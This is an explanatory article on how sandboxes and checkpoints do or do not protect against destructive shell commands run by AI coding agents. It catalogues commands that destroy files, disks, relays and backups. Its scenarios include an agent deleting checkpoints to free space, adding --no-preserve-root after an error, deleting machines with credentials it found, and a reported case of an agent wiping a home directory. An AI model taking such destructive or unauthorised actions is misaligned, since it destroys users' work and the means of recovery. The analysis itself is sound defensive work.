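# Whether sandboxes and checkpoints can protect against destructive commands aimed at the environment itself

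## What does it mean for a command to damage the environment that runs it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. Many of these actions are shell commands, short lines of text that tell an operating system to do things such as install a package or delete a directory. Because some commands go wrong, developers often run them in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach outside it. Many systems also save checkpoints, copies of the environment's earlier state that they can restore after a mistake. Both safeguards work best when a command damages something other than the safeguards themselves. A command that wipes the sandbox's disk, stops the program that delivers commands to it, or deletes the checkpoints may remove the means of undoing the damage.

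### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` (the command that lists files). If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

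The model acts on its environment only by producing text, which other programs carry out before returning the results as text. Those results are the model's only source of information about any damage it has done, and the damage may have broken the programs that return them.

The parts of the loop can run on different machines. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes two layouts. In the first, the agent runs inside the sandbox, next to the files it edits, and the user talks to it over a network. In the second, the harness runs on the developer's own machine or server and sends each command to a remote sandbox, which adds some network delay to every call. Chase, who writes for the agent-software company LangChain, notes that in the second layout the agent keeps its state (its conversation history and memory) if the sandbox fails.

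According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, so when a container failed, the session was lost. They then moved the harness and the log out. Now, when a container fails, the harness receives a failed tool call and passes the error to the model, which can request a new container built from a standard recipe. OpenAI's developer guide, *Sandbox Agents*, describes the same separation and calls the single-container layout convenient for prototypes. However, a new container built from a recipe does not restore files that existed only in the failed one.

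Even when the harness runs outside the sandbox, a program inside usually has to receive its commands. In sandboxes hosted by E2B, this program is envd, which handles file operations and starts processes, according to the Agent Sandbox documentation. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that current frameworks use a resident helper of this kind to keep an agent's running programs alive between commands. Because the helper runs inside the sandbox, the commands it relays could damage it.

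### Sandboxes, disks and checkpoints

Of the several kinds of sandbox, containers and microVMs matter most here. A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, the machine outside the sandbox. A developer who runs a test suite in a container sees what looks like a complete Linux system, but the host's kernel handles every request. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and virtual disk, so if its kernel crashes, the host's kernel keeps running. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, gives each agent its own microVM, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

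A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

The running example is an agent with administrator rights in a small Linux virtual machine. The harness runs on the host. The machine's only virtual disk, which is 20 GiB, holds a project directory with the code of a web shop, including two days of work that exists nowhere else; a helper program that relays commands from the harness and returns their output; and a directory of saved checkpoints. Every piece of this setup exists in real systems. Docker gives its agents administrator rights inside the microVM. DeltaBox, a research sandbox, keeps checkpoint data on the virtual machine's own disk and has a helper inside the machine carry out the steps of a rollback. The hosting company Fly.io does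 this differently in its Sprites, which are virtual machines for quick, disposable use. *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains that the checkpoint service runs inside the virtual machine but outside an inner container that holds the user's code, and that the checkpoint data goes to object storage, a remote service that holds files over the network.

The operating system addresses the disk as a block device, a sequence of numbered, unnamed blocks. The example's disk has 5,242,880 blocks of 4 KiB each. The file system keeps a map of which blocks belong to which file, recording, for instance, that `orders.py` occupies blocks 70,000 to 70,003. A program with administrator rights can usually write to the blocks directly, bypassing this map, and then file names and permissions offer no protection. The project and the checkpoints are in separate directories, but they are separated only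 in the map.

A checkpoint is a saved state, and rollback is the return to it. Suppose the system saves the web shop's machine at 10:00, the agent upgrades a database library, and at 10:20 the tests fail. Rollback puts the machine back to 10:00, and twenty minutes of other edits disappear too. Shortening the conversation does not achieve the same thing. Dong and colleagues make the point about commands such as `rm`, which deletes files: the effects stay on disk whatever the harness does to the prompt. (Some checkpoints record only files, others also the memory of running programs.)

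Saving a full copy of a disk after every command would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write. The checkpoint and the live state share all unchanged data, and the system stores only later changes separately. DeltaBox does this by freezing the current layer of files and adding an empty writable layer on top; a rollback switches back to the frozen layers. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues analysed, each agent step changed on average about 0.005% of the file system, which on a full 20 GiB disk would be roughly 1 MiB. Because checkpoints share data, twenty checkpoints of an unchanged file can all depend on a single physical copy, and a fault in that copy damages the file in every checkpoint.

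### Host, working files, machinery

A destructive command in the example can harm the host, the working files inside the sandbox, or the components that run commands and restore state (the relay, the checkpoints, and any programs a rollback needs). It can easily damage one of these without damaging the others. If the agent deletes the project directory, the relay still works and the checkpoints remain, so a rollback can restore whatever they recorded. If the agent stops the relay, the files remain, but the harness can no longer send anything into the sandbox, including an instruction to roll back. If the agent overwrites the entire disk, it destroys both the project and the checkpoints.

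The host survives all three. By the standard the sandbox's designers set, the sandbox worked.

Docker's documentation states that standard explicitly. Its *Security model* gives the agent full control inside the virtual machine, including `sudo`, which lets an ordinary account run commands as an administrator, and says the agent can reach nothing on the host except what the user shares. Docker's account of the isolation layers adds that the control is the boundary of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, "not in-VM privilege separation". The web shop's code and the relay are both on the agent's side of that boundary, so nothing separates them. The design is sensible for its purpose, which is to protect the user's laptop while letting the agent install packages and start services, as a developer needs to.

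A sandbox that protects the host does not necessarily protect the work inside it. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* advises users whose agent goes off track to delete the sandbox and start fresh, with "nothing to roll back on your host". That is mostly right for the host. But if two days of work exist only in the virtual machine, deleting the sandbox destroys that work, because according to Docker's documentation, removal deletes the machine and everything inside it. The agent can also delete files on the host if the user shares a project directory with write access, which Docker's `sbx run` command does by default.

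*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxing as a way to limit the harm that erroneous commands do outside the sandbox. For harm inside the sandbox, the system adds a separate mechanism with its own checkpoints and rollback procedure.

The division between working files and machinery is less clear than the one between inside and outside. Programs on Linux share libraries, so a careless clean-up of a system directory could break both the web shop's tests and the relay at once. What counts as machinery also depends on the layout. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the machinery includes the agent loop, so a command can stop that too.

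### Five conditions for recovery

Five conditions determine whether the web shop recovers after a destructive command. They are a way of organizing the evidence and do not come from a standard or paper.

1. A checkpoint precedes the damage.
2. The checkpoint covers what the command damaged.
3. The checkpoint survives the damage together with its restore path, meaning the programs, credentials and connections that a rollback needs.
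4. The system still keeps the checkpoint when somebody notices the damage.
5. Nobody outside has acted on the damaged state.

Any one of these failures is enough to lose something, though how much varies widely. A system that saves once an hour can lose up to an hour of work even if everything else goes well. Guo and colleagues let the caller decide whether to save after every tool call or after several, which determines how much unsaved work a bad command can destroy. Gaps in coverage can be harder to notice. According to OpenAI's guide, snapshots of its agents' workspaces skip mounted remote storage, so if a user mounts a folder of documents that way, rolling back will restore the workspace but leave the agent's changes to the documents in place.

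A checkpoint also doesn't help if the machine can't start after a restore. In a thread on Fly.io's forum, *Unrecoverable sprites after checkpoint restore*, a user reported machines that failed to start after a restore and that their team had never been able to recover. A reply explained that a series of interdependent processes manages a Sprite's file system, and that the error appears when one of them doesn't start. One complaint isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to include the restore path in the same condition as the checkpoint.

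Recovery can also fail if nobody notices the damage in time. Guo and colleagues observe that agents write and run commands without human review, and may break a production system before the user notices. If the system has a retention window of three days, it keeps no checkpoint older than that. When the agent corrupts the web shop's price table on Monday and nobody notices until a customer complains on Friday, every remaining checkpoint contains the corrupted table.

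No amount of storage can satisfy the condition about outsiders. Guo and colleagues give the case of a data-cleaning agent that changes records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. If a rollback reverts only the report, the report and the database disagree. Their system uses compensating actions, which are new operations that offset earlier ones. Before a supported database command runs, the system stores the old values of the affected rows, and during a rollback it writes them back, undoing the latest change first. They state that this guarantee assumes no other customer of the service affects the data the agent reads or changes. That assumption would be hard to maintain in a web shop that is in use. Re-inserting a deleted order repairs the table, but it does not stop a parcel that the warehouse has already shipped to a wrong address.

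### Accident, poor judgement and intent

The same destructive command can result from an accident, poor judgement or intent. In an accident, the command does something the agent didn't plan. For example, the agent means to clear a temporary directory, but the variable that should hold the directory's name is empty, so the deletion starts somewhere else. With poor judgement, the command does what the agent planned, but the plan was bad. For example, the disk is full, and the agent deletes the checkpoint directory, the largest thing on it, to make room for a build. With intent, the agent aims to cause the damage or to make recovery impossible.

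Whether the cause is an accident, poor judgement or intent to harm, the disk looks the same afterwards and the same five conditions apply. The cause does affect how likely the conditions are to fail together. An accident damages the checkpoints only if they happen to be where the command acts, so moving them somewhere less exposed helps a good deal. An agent with poor judgement may pick them out by name because they are large and look disposable, so a design has to allow for an agent that targets them without meaning harm. An agent that intended harm could look for the weakest condition, and defending against that requires assumptions about the agent's abilities that rollback alone does not supply. Guo and colleagues write about unintended effects, such as deleted files that a task required, wrong packages and incorrect database writes. What follows is likewise mainly concerned with accidents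 and poor judgement by agents with legitimate access, which can delete the only copy of two days' work without malice if they have administrator rights.

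## Which commands can destroy an environment, and what do they destroy?

A command can damage an environment by deleting files, changing who may use them, overwriting the disk underneath them, or altering what the machine needs in order to start. It can also stop the relay, use up the disk or memory, remove older copies, or ask the hosting service to delete the whole machine. Deleting files is the most familiar of these, but it often leaves more behind than the others. Each leaves different things intact and needs a different repair. Some commands stop the relay from responding, but others return an ordinary success message, so the agent may not find out about the damage.

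### Recursive deletion

Linux stores a file's name separately from its contents. A directory is a list of names, and each name points to an inode, a record of the file's size, its owner and the numbers of the disk blocks that hold its contents. When the `rm` command deletes `orders.py`, it calls the kernel's `unlink` function, which removes the name from the directory. According to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)*, the kernel then frees the file's space if that was its last name and no process has it open. The blocks become available for reuse, but the kernel doesn't normally erase them, so the code stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. For this reason, the manual page for GNU *rm*, the version on most Linux systems, says a deleted file's contents are usually recoverable.

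Recovering deleted files is unreliable in an agent's sandbox because builds and package installations keep writing new files, which may overwrite the deleted data. Many Linux systems also periodically send the disk a list of free blocks, and the disk may then discard their contents.

A recursive deletion works through a directory tree file by file, so interrupting it saves whatever it has not reached. It lists a directory, unlinks the files in it, then descends into each subdirectory and removes it once it is empty.

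If the deletion starts at the root directory, `/`, it eventually removes the system's own programs. *Slash is Safe*, Beck's account of adding a safeguard to `rm` on Solaris, describes the machine as "a warm brick" once something like libc is gone. Libc is a library that nearly every program loads when it starts. On Linux, the deletion usually continues after libc is gone because `rm` already has it in memory. The relay also has it in memory and may keep accepting requests, but when the harness requests `ls`, the relay can't start it, and the agent receives an error about a missing file. The error is accurate, but an agent could easily read it as a missing package and try to install one.

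Damage is harder to judge when deleted files are still open, because the kernel keeps their data until they are closed. The web shop's database keeps its data files open, so it can go on answering queries after they are deleted. An administrator who notices in time can copy the data out through the running process. Restarting the database, a natural response when a system misbehaves, closes the files and lets the kernel free their space. This delay in freeing space can also mislead an agent that is short of disk space. If it deletes a 6 GiB log that the web server still has open, the disk stays as full as before, and the agent may look for something else to delete.

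### How a path comes to mean more than intended

The shell can change a command's arguments before `rm` receives them. For instance, it replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home directory. Suppose a script with a quoting mistake creates a directory in the project literally named `~`. The agent sees it in a listing, assumes it is junk and runs `rm -rf ~`. The shell passes `rm` the path of the home directory, so `rm` deletes that instead of the stray directory.

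A stray space can have a larger effect. GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, in which the space turns one path into two, the first of them the root directory. GNU `rm` therefore refuses by default to delete any directory that resolves to `/`. This protects the root directory in that example, but it doesn't prevent `rm` from deleting the home directory, the project, or `/etc`, where Linux keeps its settings. It doesn't stop `rm -rf /*` either, because the shell expands the asterisk into a list of top-level directories, none of which is the root itself. The `--no-preserve-root` option turns the protection off, and it appears in the error message from `rm`. A person may reconsider on seeing that message, but an agent that treats error messages as instructions for getting the command to work may add the option.

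The protection also depends on how a program recognises the root directory. Ubuntu has adopted uutils, a rewrite of the GNU tools in Rust. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026) describes a flaw in the uutils `rm`, which checked the text of the path instead of the identity of the directory. A recursive deletion could therefore reach the root under another name, through a symbolic link (a small file that holds the path of another file or directory). Ubuntu lists release 25.10 as vulnerable and 26.04 as unaffected. According to Funk's *uutils coreutils CVEs* (2026), the newer release keeps GNU's `rm` because an audit found races in the rewrite. Races are errors that depend on what other programs do between a check and the action that follows it.

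Funk, who works on the GNU tools, says he may be overestimating how much such bugs matter in practice. But one bug on his list could mislead an agent. The uutils `rm` correctly rejected `.`, the current directory, but accepted `./`, which means the same thing. It then deleted everything in the directory and reported "Invalid input", so an agent reading the output would reasonably conclude that nothing had been deleted.

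Links can also cause unintended deletions in ordinary use. When `rm` deletes a directory tree that contains a symbolic link, it removes the link and leaves the target alone, according to the Linux manual. But if `cache` is a link to a shared package store, the shell expands `cache/*` in `rm -rf cache/*` to the files in the store, and `rm` deletes them. On Windows, a junction is a directory entry that redirects to another directory. Many programs treat it as a normal folder, and a deletion tool that doesn't check for junctions will follow one and delete the contents of the target directory. Some JavaScript package managers create junctions inside project folders, so an agent can encounter them while cleaning up a build.

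A mount attaches a directory from another disk, or from elsewhere on the same disk, at some point in the directory tree. In an example from GNU's manual, a developer builds a throwaway system in a subdirectory and mounts `/home` inside it for convenience. Weeks later the developer forgets about the mount, deletes the subdirectory and loses everyone's home directory. The project folder that Docker shares with its sandboxes is also a mount.

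The option `--one-file-system` makes `rm` skip directories that belong to another file system. Debian's *one-file-system.sh*, a test that ships with the GNU tools, mounts a directory from a different partition inside a tree, deletes the tree, and checks that `rm` skips the mounted directory and returns an error. The option doesn't skip a mounted `/home` that is on the same file system as the tree, and it doesn't protect a mount that the user names directly. GNU offers `--preserve-root=all` for directly named mounts, although Chazelas (2020) reported that this check had a race condition. None of these options helps if the agent deletes the directory it meant to delete but should have kept it.

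### Ownership and permissions

The `chown` command changes a file's owner and `chmod` changes its permissions. Running either one recursively from the root directory can leave a system unusable, even though it deletes nothing.

In 2020 a support technician, Harald Koch, told the GNU developers about two customers who, independently and within a week, had run a command that gave every file on the system to the web server's account. Each was trying to fix a misconfigured network share. Koch wrote that restoring the backups and getting the systems working again took a very big effort. In a reply, *Safety option "--preserve-root" in chown/chgrp*, Meyering (2020) supported making the root protection a default for `chown` and `chgrp`, as it already was for `rm`. GNU's manual still lists the protection as off by default, citing tradition and the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems.

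Such a command would break `sudo` on the web shop's machine. The program works only if the administrator account owns it and the file carries a special permission bit, which the kernel clears when the owner changes. An agent that depends on `sudo` would immediately lose the rights it needs to repair the damage. A `chmod` that removes every permission does more damage, because even the administrator account can't start a program that nobody has permission to execute, and that includes `chmod` itself. Programs already in memory keep running, so the relay may still answer, but each new command fails with "Permission denied".

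All the file contents survive, but the machine loses the record of who owned each file and who could use it, because the new values replace the old ones in the inode. Some package managers can restore the right values for system files, but not for the project or the database.

Meyering and GNU's manual both argue that these commands may be more dangerous than `rm`, since they work faster and damage more files before the user can interrupt them. Speed matters less with an agent, which usually waits for a command to finish, than with a person who might notice the mistake and stop it. Misleading output may matter more. Funk's list includes a flaw in the uutils versions of `chmod` and `chown`, which took their exit code (the number that signals success or failure) from the last file alone, so a recursive change could fail on thousands of files and still return success. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35338*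 (2026) reports that the root protection in the rewritten `chmod` checked only for a literal `/`, so an equivalent path such as `/../` got past it.

### Raw writes, reformatting and discard

An administrator can bypass the file system and write directly to the block device. People install disk images this way, often with the `dd` command.

Suppose the agent means to write an image to a spare disk but names the machine's only disk. After 100 MiB, it has overwritten 25,600 of the 5,242,880 blocks, less than 0.5%. It has not reached `orders.py`, which begins at block 70,000. But the start of a disk commonly holds the partition table, the file system's main record and many of its inodes, so the kernel can no longer find the file, even though its contents are intact. A specialist might still recover it, because file systems such as ext4, which is common on Linux, keep spare copies of the main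 record further along the disk, and recovery tools can search for recognisable contents. If the write runs to the end of the disk, nothing is left to recover. At 500 MB per second, overwriting all 20 GiB, including the checkpoints, would take about 43 seconds.

The machine can seem healthy through much of this. Linux keeps recently used files, directory entries and inodes in memory, and often uses those copies instead of reading the disk. The relay and the database are already running, and if the agent checks its work with `ls`, the listing may look unchanged. But a program that needs something not in memory may crash, read nonsense or receive an input/output error. The kernel may detect inconsistent records and switch the file system to read-only. It may also write some of its cached records over the new data on the disk, leaving a mixture of the two. A restart clears the memory, and the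 machine probably won't boot afterwards.

Files still in memory can therefore be copied to another machine before the restart. For the same reason, a quick check by the agent gives almost no evidence that the disk is intact.

Reformatting writes a new, empty file system over the old one. Much of the old data may remain in blocks that the new file system marks as free, unless the formatting tool discards the disk's contents first, as some do by default. The usual tools refuse to format a disk that is in use unless the user forces them, but `dd` writes to a disk without checking whether it is in use.

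A discard command marks disk blocks as no longer needed. Solid-state drives use this information to manage their memory cells, and the host of a virtual machine can use it to reclaim space. Discarding free blocks is routine maintenance, and its only drawback is that deleted files become harder to recover. But discarding every block on a device can empty it in seconds without overwriting the data. The blocks then typically read as zeros, and the host of a virtual disk may already have reallocated the space. Of the ways to destroy a disk's contents from inside the machine, this one probably leaves the least recoverable data for the time it takes.

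### Boot settings and firmware variables

Some files matter only when the machine starts. If the agent deletes the kernel file from the boot directory, or puts a wrong entry in the list of disks to mount, the web shop keeps working because the kernel is in memory and the disks are already mounted. The fault appears at the next restart, perhaps days later, with nothing to connect it to the command. The project files survive, and someone who can attach the disk to another machine can correct the settings.

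On physical computers, a command can damage more than the contents of the disk. Before an operating system loads, the computer runs firmware, which is software on a chip that tests the hardware and finds a program to start. Modern firmware follows a standard called UEFI and keeps its settings in variables, also on a chip. A Linux component called efivarfs presents these variables as files under `/sys/firmware/efi/efivars`, so a recursive deletion treats them like any other files.

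The Next Web's *Running a single delete command in Linux can permanently brick some laptops* (2016) quotes an early 2016 post on an Arch Linux forum by the owner of an MSI notebook. The owner and a friend wanted to remove an old installation and thought it would be fun to watch the system break, so they ran `rm -rf` on the root directory with the protection switched off. They had unmounted everything they thought important. When they then tried to enter the firmware's settings, the screen stayed dark and the disk light came on for a second, according to the owner's description in NDTV's *This wrong command could brick your Linux laptop*.

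Jones (2016), a kernel developer, gave a more precise explanation than The Next Web, which attributed the failure to missing firmware. In *efi*, a patch to the Linux kernel, Jones wrote that some manufacturers' firmware kept driver data in these variables, needed the data for its start-up test, and couldn't recreate it. Deleting the files removed the data, and the computer failed before it could load anything that might have repaired it. Jones called these flaws "100% bugs" in the firmware but argued that it shouldn't be easy to disable a machine by accident before they were fixed.

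His patch had to leave deletion possible because legitimate tools need it. He considered it hopeless to work out which variables were dangerous on which machines, so the patch makes the kernel mark every variable immutable except those on a short list of well-known ones. When `rm` reaches an immutable file, it fails to delete it and moves on. A tool that needs to remove the variable must clear the mark first. The Linux kernel documentation's *efivarfs* still describes this arrangement and notes that it prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate removal.

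Reviewers asked why the kernel couldn't make the files read-only. Steve McIntyre answered that ordinary read-only permissions wouldn't stop the administrator account, which owned the files. Lindholm (2016), in *efi*, added that the aim was only to keep people from triggering the fault by accident, and that someone determined to break such a machine could do so under any operating system.

Others wanted the whole directory to be read-only until a tool needed to write to it. Cleaver (2016), in *systemd should mount efivarfs as read-only by default*, asked the Fedora project for this. Fedora closed the request because the developers of systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, had already declined. Matthew Garrett, who wrote efivarfs, defended the writable default in a reader discussion on the news site LWN. Replying to linuxrocks123 (2016), in *Ubuntu 16.04 LTS (Xenial Xerus) released*,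 he objected that a change would break people's deployment scripts, and said that the kernel fix had been applied to every stable version. OpenRC, an alternative to systemd, chose read-only. A developer explained in Gentoo's bug tracker in 2017 that this was meant to keep administrators from removing variables by accident.

On Gentoo's developer mailing list that year, one participant questioned the priorities, since nothing comparable stopped the administrator from writing to the disk device, which seemed much more likely to cause harm. Another replied that a raw write destroys data but leaves the hardware intact. The first view seems more relevant to an agent's sandbox, where the firmware can be replaced but the two days of work on the disk can't. A virtual machine's firmware is software that the host supplies, and any variables it keeps are in a replaceable file on the host.

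The episode still shows how a small obstacle can protect against accidents. A mark that one extra command could clear stopped a broad deletion from reaching something there was no reason to delete. The mark would do little against an agent that reads the refusal, looks up the command that clears it and runs that command.

### Stopping the relay or cutting the network

An agent can stop the relay by accident. Suppose the relay and a test server are both Python programs, and the test server has stopped responding. If the agent kills all Python processes to stop the server, it also kills the relay. The harness then doesn't receive the command's result and can't determine whether the server was killed, because only the relay could have reported it.

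A mistyped command can do this too. Funk's list includes a case where the uutils rewrite of `kill` misinterpreted `kill -1`. GNU's version treats the number as a signal and reports that no process was specified. The uutils version instead tried to terminate every process visible to the caller, which for an administrator could be nearly everything on the machine.

If the relay listens on a network connection, the agent can also cut it off by adding a firewall rule that blocks the connection. The relay keeps running, but nothing reaches it. Some virtual machines use a direct channel to the host, which such a rule doesn't affect. The harness may get no response whether the relay is dead, the connection is blocked or the command is just slow.

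A restart often fixes both faults if the relay starts automatically and the firewall rule was temporary. The agent can't trigger the restart by the usual route, so the host has to do it. Restarting erases work that existed only in memory, such as a half-finished calculation.

### Exhausting disk, memory or process slots

Exhausting a resource damages an environment by depriving other programs of it. A full disk doesn't normally harm existing files, but many programs save a file by emptying it and then writing the new version. On a full disk, the file is emptied but the write fails, so an attempt to add one line to `orders.py` can leave the file empty. Funk's list includes a flaw in the uutils `dd` that hid some full-disk errors, so the tool could report a backup as successful when it contained old or garbage data.

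Simple copying can fill a disk. Some Linux device files supply endless data when a program reads them. According to the same list, the uutils `cp` read from such a file during a recursive copy and stored the output, when it should have recreated the device file. When the rewritten `mv` moved a directory to another disk, it wrongly replaced each symbolic link with a full copy of the link's target, so a loop of links could make it copy without end.

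When memory runs out, the kernel ends a process to free some. It generally picks a large one, which might be the web shop's database, but it can also end the relay unless somebody has exempted it. Linux also limits how many processes can exist at a time, and a script that keeps starting copies of itself can reach that limit. The relay then keeps running but can't start any command, including the one that would stop the script.

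The damage usually disappears once something frees the resource, and a restart clears memory and process slots. It doesn't clear a full disk. Error messages are fairly explicit as long as the relay can deliver them, and "No space left on device" leaves little doubt about the cause. The risk is that the agent then deletes the checkpoints to make room. (Snapshots can also use up a disk by themselves.)

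Firmware storage can fill up too. The Arch Linux bug report *pstore can fill EFI storage, prevent machines from booting* describes a feature that saves kernel crash records in the firmware's variables. Enough records could fill the space and stop the machine from starting. Filling storage can therefore do lasting harm even if no one deletes a file, though the reporter described this problem as hard to reproduce.

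### Deleting history, snapshots or backups

Some commands destroy a project's history but leave its current files intact. The web shop's code is probably under Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, by default in a hidden directory inside the project itself. If the agent deletes that directory to fix a confusing error, it deletes every earlier version stored there. An agent that forces its own version onto a shared server can also replace the history there, although colleagues' machines may still hold the old one. Other commands destroy current work. A Git command that resets the project to its last recorded version discards changes made since then, and if the agent hasn't recorded the two days of work, Git can't restore it.

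Deleting snapshots or backups works the same way. The tests still pass, the shop still takes orders, and the command correctly reports success. In terms of the five conditions, the agent has removed the checkpoint before there is any damage to recover from. Nobody has a reason to check the backups until something else goes wrong, perhaps weeks later, and by then it may be hard to trace the deletion to its cause.

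### Deleting the machine through a management interface

Hosting services let customers create and delete machines by sending requests over the network. Each request carries a credential, a secret string that proves the sender has an account. Developers often leave credentials in configuration files. An agent may find them there, or the developer may have meant the agent to use them. A single request can delete a machine or a volume, which is a virtual disk that the service can attach to a machine.

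The kernel doesn't check permissions for the deletion, because the request is ordinary network traffic. The hosting service carries it out if the credential is valid. An agent without administrator rights in its sandbox can therefore delete the entire sandbox, or another machine on which it has never run a command. Poor judgement alone can cause this, for example if the agent mistakes a volume with an unhelpful name for a leftover from testing.

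What survives a deletion depends on the service's rules and how the customer has set up the account. Some services keep deleted volumes for a while, and some delete a volume's snapshots along with it. If the agent deletes its own machine, a harness on the host receives a connection error, but if it deletes a different machine, the agent gets a success message. The service's log may be the only full record of what happened.

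### The classes compared

The table assumes the layout of the web shop, with the harness on the host and the relay in the virtual machine.

| Class | Layer it hits | What survives | Who can still see the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | File names and directories | Files not yet reached; open files until they close; freed blocks until reuse or discard | The agent, until the programs it needs are gone; then the host |
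| Ownership or permission change | Inodes | All file contents | The agent, through errors, while the relay runs; the host, by reading the disk |
| Raw write, reformatting or discard | Block device | Blocks the command didn't reach or discard; data in memory until a restart | Possibly nobody at first, unless someone reads the disk directly; later the agent, through errors, and the host |
| Boot settings and firmware variables | Start-up | Files on the disk; the running system until it restarts | The agent, if it checks before the restart; afterwards only the host |
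| Stopping the relay or cutting the network | Connection to the harness | All files and usually most other programs | The host, mainly as silence |
| Exhaustion | Disk space, memory, process slots | Existing files, except those a program was rewriting | The agent, if the relay can still start commands; the host, by measuring use |
| Deleting history, snapshots or backups | Older copies | The current files | Anyone who lists the copies, but no error prompts them to |
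| Deletion through a management interface | The whole machine or volume | Copies that the deletion doesn't cover | The hosting service and the account holder; the harness, as a lost connection |

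## How much of this damage does the sandbox boundary stop?

A sandbox boundary stops a destructive command only if the command must cross it to do damage. The sandbox's design determines what a command can reach without crossing. Some sandboxes run the agent on the user's own system and restrict where its commands can write, while containers and microVMs separate the commands from that system.

To compare these designs, suppose the web shop's developer keeps the project in a folder in a laptop's home directory, next to family photos and access keys. One day the agent mistakenly runs `rm -rf /*`, which GNU's protection of the root directory doesn't stop. On another day it mistakenly overwrites the whole disk with a raw write. A flaw in a kernel or hypervisor could let a program past any of these boundaries, but neither mistake depends on such a flaw.

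### Write rules by path

The coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and the agent in the Zed code editor, can all run commands directly on the user's machine, under the user's account. Each agent's sandbox is a set of rules about which directories those commands may change.

On Linux, all of them use bubblewrap, a small program that runs a command with its own set of mounts. Typically it mounts the whole file system read-only, mounts the project again with write access, and then mounts any protected paths inside the project read-only. On macOS they use Seatbelt, a framework in which the kernel checks each write against a list of rules. In both cases, the kernel applies the limit to the running program, regardless of how the command is worded. As Anthropic points out, the limit therefore holds even if a command does more than its name suggests. It also holds when a stray space or misread tilde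 makes a deletion larger than intended.

Under these rules, `rm -rf /*` fails on nearly everything, so the system's programs, the photos and the keys survive. But `rm` carries on after an error, so it eventually enters the project folder, where it has write access, and deletes the code. It reports the files it couldn't delete and normally prints nothing about the ones it did, so an agent that sees thousands of error lines could reasonably conclude that the sandbox had blocked the whole command.

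The whole-disk overwrite does nothing on a normally configured laptop, because only the administrator account can write to the disk device and bubblewrap prevents `sudo` from giving a command those rights.

### Containers

A container hides most of the host from the commands inside it. Its files usually come in layers, with a read-only image holding the system's programs and a writable layer on top. When `rm` deletes a program that came from the image, the file system records the deletion in the writable layer and leaves the image unchanged, so a new container started from that image still has the program. Files that the agent created exist only in the writable layer, so deleting them is permanent.

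The laptop's home directory isn't part of this view, so `rm -rf /*` can't reach the photos or keys. It deletes the container's own files and breaks any relay that runs there. It also deletes the project files on the laptop if the project folder is mounted from there, as it is in a dev container, a common setup in which a code editor runs the agent inside a container. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any approach with a writable project mount, including a virtual machine, leaves that code open to modification.

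Two further protections guard against raw writes. Linux lists devices as entries in the directory `/dev`, and a container's version normally has a few harmless ones, such as a source of random numbers, but no disks. The kernel also checks which devices the container may open, so adding an entry for the disk would not be enough to write to it. Linux also divides the administrator's rights into separate powers called capabilities, and Docker withholds most of them by default, including the one needed to mount file systems. An administrator inside a container can install packages and change who owns a file, but has far less power than one on the host.

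In a standard Docker container, an agent's attempt to overwrite the host's disk doesn't damage it. If the agent uses `dd` to write to `/dev/sda`, a common name for a Linux machine's first disk, `dd` creates an ordinary file with that name because the container has no such device. Docker keeps the container's `/dev` in memory with a limit of 64 MiB, so the command soon stops with "No space left on device", even if the host's disk has free space.

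Containers are weaker against resource exhaustion. A container's writable layer takes up space on the host's disk, and its processes use the host's memory. Unless someone sets limits, an agent in a container on a Linux laptop can use up the laptop's disk space or memory.

### MicroVMs

The whole-disk overwrite works inside a microVM, but the disk is virtual. When the guest's kernel writes to a block, the hypervisor redirects the write to storage the host has set aside for that machine, often a single large file. In that case, block 70,000 is a position about 273 MiB into the file, and no block number refers to anything beyond the file's end. If the agent overwrites all 5,242,880 blocks, it destroys the guest's system, the checkpoints and any project files on the disk. The host's file system stays intact but now contains a 20 GiB file of useless data.

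MicroVMs protect the laptop best, but this mistake does the most damage inside one. It would have destroyed nothing under path rules or in a standard container, but only because both withhold rights that the agent often needs. The difference is therefore a poor reason to avoid microVMs.

The damage also depends on where the project is stored. Docker's *Architecture* describes three ways to give a microVM its files. With a direct mount, the default for `sbx run`, the files stay on the laptop, and every operation on them passes through to the laptop's file system. `rm -rf /*` therefore deletes them, but the raw overwrite doesn't affect them because they aren't stored on the virtual disk.

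In clone mode, Docker mounts the laptop's repository read-only and the agent works on a private copy inside the sandbox. Both mistakes destroy the copy but leave the original intact. The developer gets the agent's work by fetching it with Git, which transfers only recorded versions, so any work the agent hasn't recorded or the developer hasn't fetched is lost. A mountless sandbox has no project folder from the laptop. Everything in it is on the virtual disk, as in the running example, so both mistakes destroy all of it.

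Docker is less careful about this in its marketing than in its documentation. In a blog post, it discusses a Reddit user's report from December 2025 that Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and wiped a Mac's home directory. Docker recommends starting the agent with `sbx run claude` and claims that the same command would then leave the host untouched. The home directory would be safe, but with the default direct mount, the command would still delete `tests`, `patches` and `plan` from the host.

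The table shows what each mistake destroys. The photos and keys survive in every case.

| Boundary and position of the project | `rm -rf /*` destroys | The whole-disk overwrite destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Path rules, project on the laptop | The project, except write-protected paths, and temporary files | Nothing |
| Container, project mounted from the laptop | The container's files and the laptop's copy of the project | Nothing |
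| Container, project inside | The container's files, including the project | Nothing |
| MicroVM, project mounted from the laptop | The guest's files and the laptop's copy of the project | The guest's disk, but not the project |
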